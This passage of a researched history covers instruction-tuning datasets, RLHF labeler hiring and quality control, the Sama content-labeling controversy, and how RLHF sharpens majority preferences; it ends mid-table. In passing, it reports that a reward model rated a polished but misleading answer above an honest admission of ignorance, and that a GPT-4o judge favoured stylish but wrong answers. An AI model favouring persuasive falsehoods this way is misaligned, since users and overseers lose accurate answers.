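Ten college graduates judged the results leniently, ignoring any irrelevant text after a correct answer and, for SQuAD, accepting three questions without answers. GPT-2 still succeeded in only 0.4% of its attempts at SNLI, 0.2% at SQuAD and 4.2% at NewsQA. NewsQA's directions ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one. In other cases the model added more highlights to the list or wrote more directions. GPT-2 also did poorly on much simpler instructions. When asked for, say, the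 fourth word of a sentence, it was right 2% of the time, while always answering "the" would have scored 6.4%.

One would expect these mistakes from a model that has learned only to continue text. Efrat and Levy thought a larger model, or one trained on instructions, might do better.

### From worker directions to training data

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues used instruction tuning in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021). They asked the creators of nine crowdsourced datasets for the instructions they had given their workers and the workers' raw answers. Most of the datasets tested reading comprehension or common sense.

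Directions for crowdworkers usually had several steps. There were seven for QASC, a dataset of questions that require combining two facts, and 19 for MC-TACO, a dataset about time and common sense. Mishra and colleagues turned the steps into separate tasks, each with its own input and output, so intermediate work such as writing wrong answers for a multiple-choice question became training data too. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, had 61 tasks and 193,000 examples.

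To give every task the same structure, the researchers sorted the directions into fields. In one MC-TACO step, workers read a sentence and wrote a question about how long something in it lasted. In shortened form, its fields looked like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Ask a question about "event duration" based on the sentence |
| Definition | Event duration means how long events typically last; brushing teeth, for example, usually takes a few minutes |
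| Things to avoid | Questions whose answer is stated in the sentence |
| Emphasis and caution | The question doesn't need a single correct answer |
| Negative example | "He spent two hours on his homework." → "How long did he do his homework?" (the sentence gives the answer) |
| Positive example | "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired." → "How long did Jack play basketball?" |

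Software joined the fields into one text and added a new sentence at the end, such as "Still, Preetam vows to marry Nandini if she meets him again." The model learned to respond with the dataset's question, "How long had they known each other?"

The researchers also edited the directions. They removed repetition, which can help people but uses up the limited amount of text a model can process, and added missing negative examples and explanations. Preparing one task took 6 to 34 hours, including up to 24 hours to extract the workers' answers from the original files. Reusing old labels was cheaper than buying new ones but still took a lot of skilled work.

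Mishra and colleagues used only written directions, so they avoided datasets with steps that involved pictures or sound. They also left out steps in which workers interacted with a model, presumably because a fixed set of inputs and outputs can't reproduce such an exchange. Tasks that software could not score reliably stayed in the training data, but the researchers didn't use them for testing.

An ordinary model for a single task learns to turn an input $x$ into an output $y$. Here the model also received the instructions $I_t$ for task $t$, so it had to learn

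$$M(I_t, x) = y$$

and then apply this to tasks it had never seen. The researchers trained BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference answer. BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. The paper calls this a 19% gain, but it is a gain of 19 points, and the score more than doubled. GPT-3, which was over a thousand times larger but had no training on these tasks, scored 24. Separate models trained on each test task averaged 66, so BART was still far from what it could have learned from labeled examples.

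Training BART on more tasks helped only if the training also included the tasks' instructions, which had been written for people. Definitions helped most with classification, where they raised the score from 7 to 50, and positive examples helped most with writing questions. Negative examples made both BART and GPT-3 worse. Removing them raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44.

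### Instructions written after the labels

Two other projects in 2021 reused existing labels but wrote new instructions. The first was Google's FLAN. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) explain in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that creating many tasks from scratch would have been "resource-intensive", so they took 62 public text datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template for movie reviews might ask whether a review was positive. To add variety, up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a review.

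The second project's model, T0, also used 62 datasets. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) invited other researchers to write the prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions did. Their main guideline, which would also have suited crowdworkers, was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand the prompt. The team left out datasets that were not in English or required special knowledge, such as biomedicine.

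Both models did well on new kinds of tasks. FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no examples in the prompt. T0 was 16 times smaller than GPT-3 but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets. Instruction tuning therefore worked without the original worker directions, though it still required some kind of instruction. When Wei and colleagues trained their model on the same data without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset and task, it did much worse on new tasks.

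FLAN's approach may also have required large models. Instruction tuning improved the 68- and 137-billion-parameter versions on new tasks but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. T0 worked with 11 billion, so there was no fixed minimum size. Still, the models' ability may explain the timing of this research better than any change in the supply of labels does.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the earlier Natural Instructions dataset to 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. The tasks came from 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project. The organizers encouraged them to reuse the directions written for crowdworkers when these were available. Other contributors reviewed each submission, usually in four to six rounds. Crowdworkers then checked the English tasks for unclear directions. The 576 non-English tasks did not get this check because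 good crowdworkers were hard to find in other languages.

| Collection | Tasks or datasets | Where the instructions came from | Average words per task definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 61 tasks | Directions for crowdworkers, edited | 134.4 |
| FLAN | 62 datasets | Written afterward by the researchers | 8.2 |
| T0 | 62 datasets | Written afterward by 36 contributors | 24.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 tasks | Directions for crowdworkers where available, others newly written | 56.6 |

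The instruction lengths measured by Wang and colleagues are the clearest evidence that some instructions were first written for crowdworkers. People who had to explain a task to crowdworkers wrote long definitions with warnings and exceptions, while people who wrote instructions for a model after the data had been labeled could often do it in one line.

### What users wanted

The mix of tasks in the datasets differed from what OpenAI's customers asked its models to do. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers sort customers' prompts by purpose. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, such as a short story about a bear who goes to the beach. Only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which were common tasks in public datasets.

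To test how much this mattered, the team trained two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on T0's, with about a million examples each. On customer prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF, so this comparison mixes the effect of the data with that of the method. A fairer comparison uses the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained only on its labelers' demonstrations. Against this version, the FLAN model won about 30% of the time and the T0 model about 27%. All three models learned by imitation, but demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts were more useful than a million examples from old datasets. However, the test favored OpenAI's data because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts.

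Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Public datasets concentrate on tasks that software can score easily, and their inputs are less varied than real users' requests. Neither reason concerns crowdworkers, but short, definite answers that suit automatic scoring are also easy to check with gold questions and majority votes. It is therefore hard to say whether researchers chose these tasks because software could score the answers or because they could check the crowdworkers' work.

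The result was reversed on public datasets. Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 English tasks it had not seen. It beat InstructGPT, which was 16 times larger, by 9.9 ROUGE-L points. Each kind of training worked best on tasks like those in its own data, so the main weakness of the old datasets was that they didn't represent what people wanted from an assistant.

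### Workers copied the examples in their directions

The old datasets also had less variety than their size suggested. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 crowdsourced benchmarks, including eight of the nine datasets behind Natural Instructions. On average, 73% of the examples that a benchmark gave its workers shared one simple word pattern, and about 61% of the items the workers wrote had the same pattern. In the MC-TACO task about event duration, all the example questions used "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions, although the workers could have asked "For how much time" or "What is the duration of".

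The researchers checked whether this was just the natural way to ask by comparing questions written with and without examples in the directions, for MC-TACO and one other dataset. The main pattern was much less common without examples. Including more examples didn't necessarily help, since in some datasets with relatively many examples, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the directions.

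Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on items with the main pattern. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the same model, the smaller one scored about 9 points lower on items without the pattern, and the larger one about 4 points lower. The researchers still warned that their findings had implications for models trained on crowdsourcing instructions. Such a model can learn the dataset creator's habits from both the directions and the answers.

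This bias started with the researchers, as the paper's title suggests. Workers may have had good reason to copy the example, because an item that looked like it was unlikely to be rejected. The study didn't test whether better-paid or more expert writers would have copied less.

### A model writes its own tasks

By late 2022 some researchers were looking for instruction data outside the old datasets. Wang, Kordi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Super-NaturalInstructions, objected in *Self-Instruct* (2022) that human-written instruction data was costly and that people mostly wrote familiar language-processing tasks. They argued that writing good data took creativity to invent a task and expertise to solve it.

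Self-Instruct started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates. Their software showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first, because otherwise its inputs tended to all have the same answer. When asked for sentences to check for grammar mistakes, for example, it usually wrote correct ones. The software discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones or that mentioned things the model couldn't process, such as pictures.

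Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in 54% of the examples.

Training GPT-3 on this flawed data raised its score on Super-NaturalInstructions' test tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 37.9 after training on a similar amount of T0's data. The researchers also tested models on 252 instructions they wrote based on things users might want, such as help with email or programming. The model trained on its own examples clearly beat versions trained on T0's or Super-NaturalInstructions' data, and was only 5 percentage points behind an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations. These results support Ouyang and colleagues' finding that the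 range of tasks mattered a great deal, even when many of the answers were wrong.

The researchers graded these answers themselves because, they said, ordinary crowdworkers couldn't judge many of the tasks, such as writing a program. The shortage of suitable people had given the team a reason to generate data by machine, and it also limited who could check the results.

A model trained on answers rewritten by a later InstructGPT model did 10% better than one trained on the original answers, but adding more of the original data made little difference beyond about 16,000 instructions. OpenAI's labelers had helped train the InstructGPT model, so the improvement still depended partly on human work.

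### Employees and volunteers

In April 2023 the software company Databricks used its own staff as labelers. It wanted to make a smaller, cheaper alternative to ChatGPT that businesses could build on, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Willison reports in *Free Dolly* that 5,000 employees wrote 15,000 requests with answers. Other recent open models had used data derived from GPT-3, but Databricks could release both its data and its model, Dolly 2.0, for commercial use.

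Databricks' dataset was about as large as InstructGPT's set of demonstrations, and the company took its task categories, such as brainstorming and summarization, from the InstructGPT paper. Databricks described the model trained on this dataset as surprisingly good at following instructions but not state of the art. The employees who wrote the demonstrations were not professional labelers, so a company could collect demonstrations on this scale without a labeling vendor.

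*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. OpenAssistant's organizers wanted an open alternative to the human feedback that a few laboratories kept private.

The volunteers were unpaid, but their work looked much like microtasks. They could write an opening request, reply to someone else's message, rate a message, or rank several replies. The organizers split conversations into single steps so that no work would be lost when people left. Points and leaderboards replaced pay, and a separate list, the "Trollboard", showed moderators which volunteers' contributions had drawn the most complaints. This suggests that microtasks suit any large group whose members come and go, whether or not they are paid by the piece.

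Many volunteers liked writing opening requests, so the organizers had to hold a lottery to decide which to continue. Replying as the assistant took more effort, often required research, and would have been one of the more expensive jobs on an ordinary labeling platform, but many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.

This system may also have harmed the training. OpenAssistant's organizers were already collecting rankings of messages written by volunteers for quality control, so they used the same rankings to train the reward model. OpenAI's reward model had instead learned from rankings of answers written by its own models. RLHF improved OpenAssistant's results on some benchmarks but not others, and Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the rankings were partly responsible.

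Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A small number of volunteers wrote a large share of the messages.

### A thousand carefully chosen examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used much less data. They thought that a model learned nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly taught it the style in which to answer. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on exactly 1,000:

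- 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.
- 200 came from the how-to site wikiHow.
- 150 were stories and other creative writing from Reddit.
- 200 were written by some of the researchers themselves.
- 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions.

Most of the work was choosing and editing. Software picked highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and removed those that were too short, too long or written in the first person. Jokes often got the most votes on Reddit, so the researchers chose the Reddit examples by hand. They describe writing varied prompts and good answers in a consistent style as "laborious".

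Crowdworkers then rated LIMA's answers as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also usually did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. In tests on a smaller model, filtering for quality and using more varied prompts both helped, while adding data of the same kind did not.

LIMA's results weaken the case that a laboratory needed a large labeling workforce to make a useful assistant. But LIMA still relied on a great deal of human labor, because many of its examples came from the work of unpaid writers and moderators on public websites. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) shows that good style can win comparisons without making a model better at the task. On school math problems, a model trained on 1,000 math examples gave more correct answers than one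 trained on LIMA's data, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, many of which were wrong.

Efrat and Levy both worked on LIMA, which used a different form of the Turking Test. On 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers 78% of the time, the same rate at which the researchers agreed with each other. The team concluded that GPT-4 had essentially passed the test for this task. Less than three years after a model had failed to follow directions written for crowdworkers in 2020, GPT-4 could follow them about as well as the workers did, at least when choosing between two answers.

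### Open data in 2025–2026

Developers of open models still use both volunteers and machine-written data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes crowdsourcing and citizen science as ways to let more people contribute to alignment data, and notes that some developers use machine-written data instead. Besides OpenAssistant, its main example of a volunteer project is Chatbot Arena, a public website started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 that covers 96 languages. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and choose the better one. They are unpaid, but have a reason to read the answers because they asked the questions.

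## How the first chat assistants hired and managed labelers, 2022–2023

The companies behind the first chat assistants paid people to compare model responses instead of asking volunteers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2-Chat all learned through RLHF, but the companies found and supervised their labelers quite differently.

| System | Labelers | What they did | How the researchers checked the work |
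|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Wrote answers, and ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time | A screening test, then close contact |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | About 30 selected workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, plus a larger group | Chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn | Reading samples of the conversations |
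| Sparrow (2022) | Paid study participants | Chose the best of several replies, and tried to make the model break a given rule | A tutorial and comprehension checks |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | Labelers hired through vendors | Wrote answers, and wrote prompts and chose between two replies | Inspecting the data by hand |

All four companies asked people to choose between answers, though they differed on how many answers to show and how much guidance to give. If the available labor had decided the question format, companies with such different labor arrangements would probably have used different formats.

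### InstructGPT's screening test and rankings

OpenAI managed InstructGPT's labelers closely, as it had in its 2020 summarization project. The new difficulty was the range of requests. Customers could ask for anything, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who would notice when an answer might hurt or offend someone. Their screening test had four parts:

- Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to cause strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
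- Candidates ranked several answers to a customer's prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team with a wide range of knowledge.

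The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but used their judgment to make the final choice. Only the agreement measures resemble the checks that labeling vendors already used, and the rest of the process is closer to a job interview.

Before ranking a set of answers, a labeler rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. A ranking task therefore took much longer than a typical microtask, but ranking nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons. To collect those comparisons as separate tasks, OpenAI would have had to show the prompt 36 times, with two answers each time.

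The real gain is smaller, because many of the pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Nine answers can be put in $9! = 362{,}880$ orders, so a full ranking carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits, about as much as 18 or 19 independent choices between two answers. That is still about four times as much information per answer read as a single comparison provides.

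The labelers OpenAI had screened agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group through the same suppliers without a screening test, and kept their work out of the training data. Labelers in this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the test doesn't seem to explain the first group's consistency. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did.

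In another check, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time, so InstructGPT had not just learned the tastes of particular individuals. But everyone in these tests came through the same two suppliers, and of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35 and almost 90% had a degree. The tests therefore can't show whether people from other backgrounds would have preferred the same answers.

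Most comparisons were labeled by only one person "for cost reasons", which hid where labelers disagreed, and the reward model averaged over their differences. OpenAI kept the team small because researchers could communicate better with a few full-time labelers.

### Anthropic lets crowdworkers decide what is helpful

Anthropic relied much more on ordinary crowdwork. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the company invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn, workers saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a second version of the task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

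About 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read some of their conversations, kept the workers whose writing was varied and sophisticated, and invited them to a Slack channel. They also hired people on Upwork, who could be paid by the hour. The regular team eventually had about 30 members, half from each site, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the weekly comparisons. They chose to do more of the work, and being paid by the task encouraged them to have quicker conversations, so the form of payment affected whose preferences the reward model mostly learned.

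Anthropic gave workers only loose guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because its researchers wanted to test the training method rather than settle the definitions. They also hoped that varied data from many judgments would be about as useful as a smaller, intensively checked dataset.

The team considered gold questions and agreement rates, the usual checks, but these depend on people labeling the same items, and here each worker had a different conversation. The team also tried having workers review each other's choices and found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to compare, so filtering by agreement would have penalized some of the most interesting conversations. The model also kept changing, which made the scores hard to interpret over time.

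Anthropic kept the open conversations and largely gave up formal quality control, whereas the labor hypothesis implies that a laboratory would choose tasks to fit the available checks. As a result, researchers and workers made the same choice only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.54 in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. The training still worked. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, presumably because training on many choices averages out individual mistakes.

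The reward model could not average out mistakes that most workers made. The researchers had told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In a separate test, the reward model confidently scored a polished but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance three times. It may have learned this preference from workers who seldom checked facts. Another possible reason is that researchers had written some of the test answers, while the model had been trained only on machine-written text.

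The researchers instructed workers in the second task to always pick the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to turn down a dangerous request well. Early models often recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest unhappiness. Better workers following the same instructions would have produced the same gap. Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced human judgments of harmfulness with AI feedback.

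For about five weeks, the company also retrained its models roughly every week and had workers talk to the new versions. It wanted comparisons between good replies, which were rare in the reward model's training data. To test whether this helped, the researchers trained one model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and weekly data. Workers clearly preferred the second model. Weekly retraining provided fresh data without the half-hour deadlines that had caused trouble at Scale in 2019.

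### Sparrow's rules for raters

DeepMind's researchers thought that asking whether a reply was harmful was too vague. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) divided good behavior into 23 rules. One forbids threatening statements, another forbids financial advice, and another forbids the model from claiming to have feelings or religious beliefs. A participant read one rule, tried to make the model break it, and then judged whether it had. In separate tasks, participants chose the best of several possible replies.

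The team wrote the rules "with our annotation process in mind". Participants got a different rule for each conversation, so every rule had to be short and make sense on its own. This is unusually direct evidence that how participants worked affected the content of a training method.

To see whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In half, participants tried to make the model break one particular rule, and in the other half they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two other people then judged each conversation against each rule.

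| | One general rule about harm | Specific rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the model broke any rule (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy of a model trained to detect violations | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| The same, using half the training data | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Accuracy here is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Both versions learned from the same judgments, but one also received the text of the rule. That version did better with half the data than the other did with all of it.

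Specific rules also directed people's attention. Participants given the general instruction rarely tried to get financial advice, even though their instructions listed it as an example. But at least 19 of the 566 conversations about general harm turned up problems that no rule covered.

Labelers who apply a rule to one conversation at a time can't detect bias that appears only across many conversations, even if they are trained sociologists. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in every reply and still mention women less often than men when asked about famous scientists. Glaese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased some biases of this kind. On one test, where zero means no bias and one means always favoring the stereotype, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

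Sparrow also searched the web and showed its sources beside its answers, so raters could check a claim without doing their own research. Raters found that the evidence supported a plausible answer 78% of the time. Showing sources let people without special knowledge judge more questions, but it also benefits users, so a shortage of expert raters can't be the whole reason for the feature.

DeepMind's policy was to pay participants at least the local living wage. An independent ethics committee reviewed the study, and participants could skip upsetting rules without penalty. The researchers saw it as another advantage of needing less data that fewer people had to read harmful text.

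### Llama 2 and over a million comparisons

Meta used far more comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 of them. At two minutes each, they would take about 47,000 hours, or a year's work for 24 people. Replies averaged 234 tokens, compared with 35 for the summaries in OpenAI's 2020 dataset, so labelers also had much more to read.

Meta's labelers first wrote a prompt, then chose between replies from two versions of the model. Meta's researchers showed them only two replies mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible. A labeler can read two replies to each of four prompts in about the time it takes to read nine replies to one. OpenAI had earlier shown its labelers more replies per prompt, perhaps because its customers were already supplying prompts.

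Labelers also marked whether the better reply was significantly better, better, slightly better, or hardly different. Anthropic had collected similar information but used it only to discard the weakest preferences. Meta built it into the reward model's training. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen reply and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and the margin $m$ is larger when the labeler's preference was stronger. Suppose the chosen reply is ahead by one point. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. This made the model for helpfulness more accurate, especially when one reply was much better. It predicted 81% of the choices that labelers had marked "significantly better", but only 55% of those where they saw almost no difference.

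Meta collected the comparisons from vendors in weekly batches so that the reward model could keep up with Llama 2-Chat's changing replies. Anthropic relied mostly on Mechanical Turk workers but had given much the same reason for retraining weekly. The pace of model training therefore explains the schedule better than the source of the labor does.

Meta was more selective about demonstrations. It set aside millions of examples from other organizations' datasets because many lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. It got better results from 27,540 demonstrations written by its vendors' labelers. But it warned that data from different vendors could still lead to markedly different models.

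They also checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised that the model's answers were often as good as the labelers'. They then moved more of the labeling effort from demonstrations to comparisons.

### Sama labels text for a safety filter

OpenAI also needed people to label harmful text to train a filter that could detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, both in ChatGPT's replies and in the text used to train later models. In November 2021, it started sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, the company that had employed people in Nairobi to mark up driving scenes, according to the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). Sama's labelers sorted the text into categories, which was separate from the work of comparing answers for RLHF.

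Sama charged $12.50 an hour under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. About three dozen workers were split into three teams, each labeling a different type of harmful content. Most took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior staff who checked their labels could earn up to $2. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama disputed these figures, saying that workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and managers.

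Workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every 2.2 to 3.6 minutes. Some passages were over 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70 passages per shift, which would allow almost eight minutes for each.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read about. They said the counseling was unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually and in groups. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

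The work was organized much like image labeling, with fixed categories, output targets and a second layer of staff who checked the results, but some questions had no clear answer. One labeler asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which it was unclear whether a character had consented to sex. The document that recorded the question contained no reply. InstructGPT's contractors could raise such cases in a chat room, but that didn't guarantee a clear answer either.

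In February 2022, Sama also began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which it had categorized as child sexual abuse. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the pilot began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted such images, and that it had not opened them. Managers told some workers that Sama had canceled the work because of a TIME investigation, published that February, into its content moderation for Facebook.

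Most of the workers moved to projects that didn't pay the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. Sama, which already had an established image-labeling business when it took on work for a chatbot company, announced in January 2023 that it would stop all text labeling and content moderation and concentrate on computer vision.

### From boxes to chatbots

Scale AI, which had started by labeling images for self-driving cars, also took on work for chatbots. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes how Remotasks, Scale's labeling website, and similar companies used the same kind of automated management for tasks that required different skills, such as drawing boxes and judging the emotions in social media posts.

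Dzieza said in the Hawaiʻi Public Radio interview *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans* (2023) that he had labeled clothes in photos, marked traffic cones for self-driving cars, and chatted with chatbots. By then, a single newcomer could find all three kinds of work. Unlike marking traffic cones, chatting with chatbots required judgment about what a reader would find useful.

### The case that judging is easier than writing

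Meta's researchers give the fullest argument that comparisons succeeded on merit. Many of them at first preferred demonstrations, because these show a model every word of a good answer, while reinforcement learning seemed "somewhat shadowy". They changed their minds after seeing the results.

Even skilled people vary widely in the style and quality of their writing, and a model that imitates them learns their worst answers along with their best. *Llama 2* argues that people are less likely to differ when they judge two answers than when they write their own. It also repeats the older points that imitation limits a model to its teachers' level and that people can judge what they could not produce, which it compares to appreciating art without being an artist.

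In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed learning rewards from people partly because users understand only implicitly what they want, which is true of surgeons and poets as well as crowdworkers. The four companies' experience also supports the merit argument, since full-time contractors, pieceworkers, study participants and vendors' labelers all gave comparisons that improved a model.

Some of the agreement between companies on using comparisons may come from copying, because later teams read the earlier papers and Meta started from InstructGPT's loss function. Glaese and colleagues point out that two chatbots from the same period, Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, used separate scores for each reply instead. BlenderBot 3's developers also asked people to suggest better replies. People could evidently do these jobs too, so the available labor did not force companies to use comparisons.

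The merit argument has a weak point, which is that it depends on who does the writing. A model that imitates labelers may be limited by the best of them, but a company can raise that limit by hiring better writers. Wide variation in quality can also reflect poor selection or rushed work. Meta's researchers found that the model wrote as well as the people who had taught it, but those people were vendors' labelers. Doctors answering medical questions might have stayed ahead of the model for longer.

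InstructGPT was also a weak test of human writing. Almost 90% of its training demonstrations answered prompts written by labelers, and many of those prompts recombined a smaller set of examples. The answers to labelers' prompts averaged 38 tokens, compared with 88 for customers' prompts. OpenAI still showed that comparisons improved a model already trained on these demonstrations, but it didn't show that comparisons would work better than spending the same money on answers from professional writers.

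Anthropic hired professional writers only to produce conversations for comparison with its finished assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant about 57% of the time. The researchers advised caution about this result. One reason for doubt is that they had trained the assistant to please crowdworkers.

Anthropic also let its Upwork contractors edit replies. The researchers recorded each edit as a comparison in which the edited version was better than the original. Fewer than 10% of the weekly comparisons came from edits. The researchers didn't explain why they offered the option only on Upwork, but hourly pay is a plausible reason, because workers paid by the task would have earned nothing extra for the time spent editing.

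Judging an answer is easier than writing one only if the judge can tell what makes it good. A person may choose the clearer of two explanations of a tax rule without knowing that both are wrong. Anthropic's broken links are a simple example of this problem. OpenAI generally told its labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This probably kept many bad judgments out of the data, but it also meant that the reward model learned least about the questions where users most needed an expert.

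The merits of comparisons are a better explanation than the use of generalist labelers for why all four companies used the method. The use of generalists explains more about why written demonstrations looked weak beside comparisons, and about which mistakes the comparisons missed. Separating the two effects would have required paying specialists both to write answers and to judge them, with the same budget for each, which none of the four companies did.

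## Labeler disagreement and the single reward model, 2022–2026

When InstructGPT's labelers ranked the same answers, any two labelers disagreed about more than a quarter of the pairs. Image labeling companies usually counted disagreement as error, but people who compare chatbot answers may want different things, such as a short reply or a detailed one. Aroyo and Welty had criticized the idea of a single correct label in 2015, but the first chat assistants still learned from reward models that combined all the labelers' choices into one score.

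### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Some disagreement can disappear before training starts. Suppose 100 people apply to be labelers. Sixty prefer short answers, 40 prefer detailed ones, and the researchers who mark the screening test prefer short answers. If the test turns away half of the 40, 75% of the remaining labelers prefer short answers. Majority votes have a similar effect. If three random labelers from the original 100 vote on each comparison, short answers win 65% of the time.

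OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT didn't noticeably increase agreement among its labelers, and most of its comparisons had only one label, so there was no vote on them. Screening and voting therefore probably removed less disagreement than the training itself.

Now suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If the reward model predicts that a labeler will choose A with probability $p$, its average loss is

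$$-(0.6 \ln p + 0.4 \ln(1-p))$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. In the Bradley–Terry model, this probability corresponds to a difference in scores of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The reward model has kept the disagreement, since it predicts that 40% of people will choose B. But reinforcement learning then looks for the language model that earns the most reward after the penalty for drifting from the original model. If $\rho$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the probabilities $\pi$ of the ideal trained model satisfy

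$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\rho(A)}{\rho(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the trained model gives answer A about 98% of the time.

| Labelers who prefer A | Share of A with a penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
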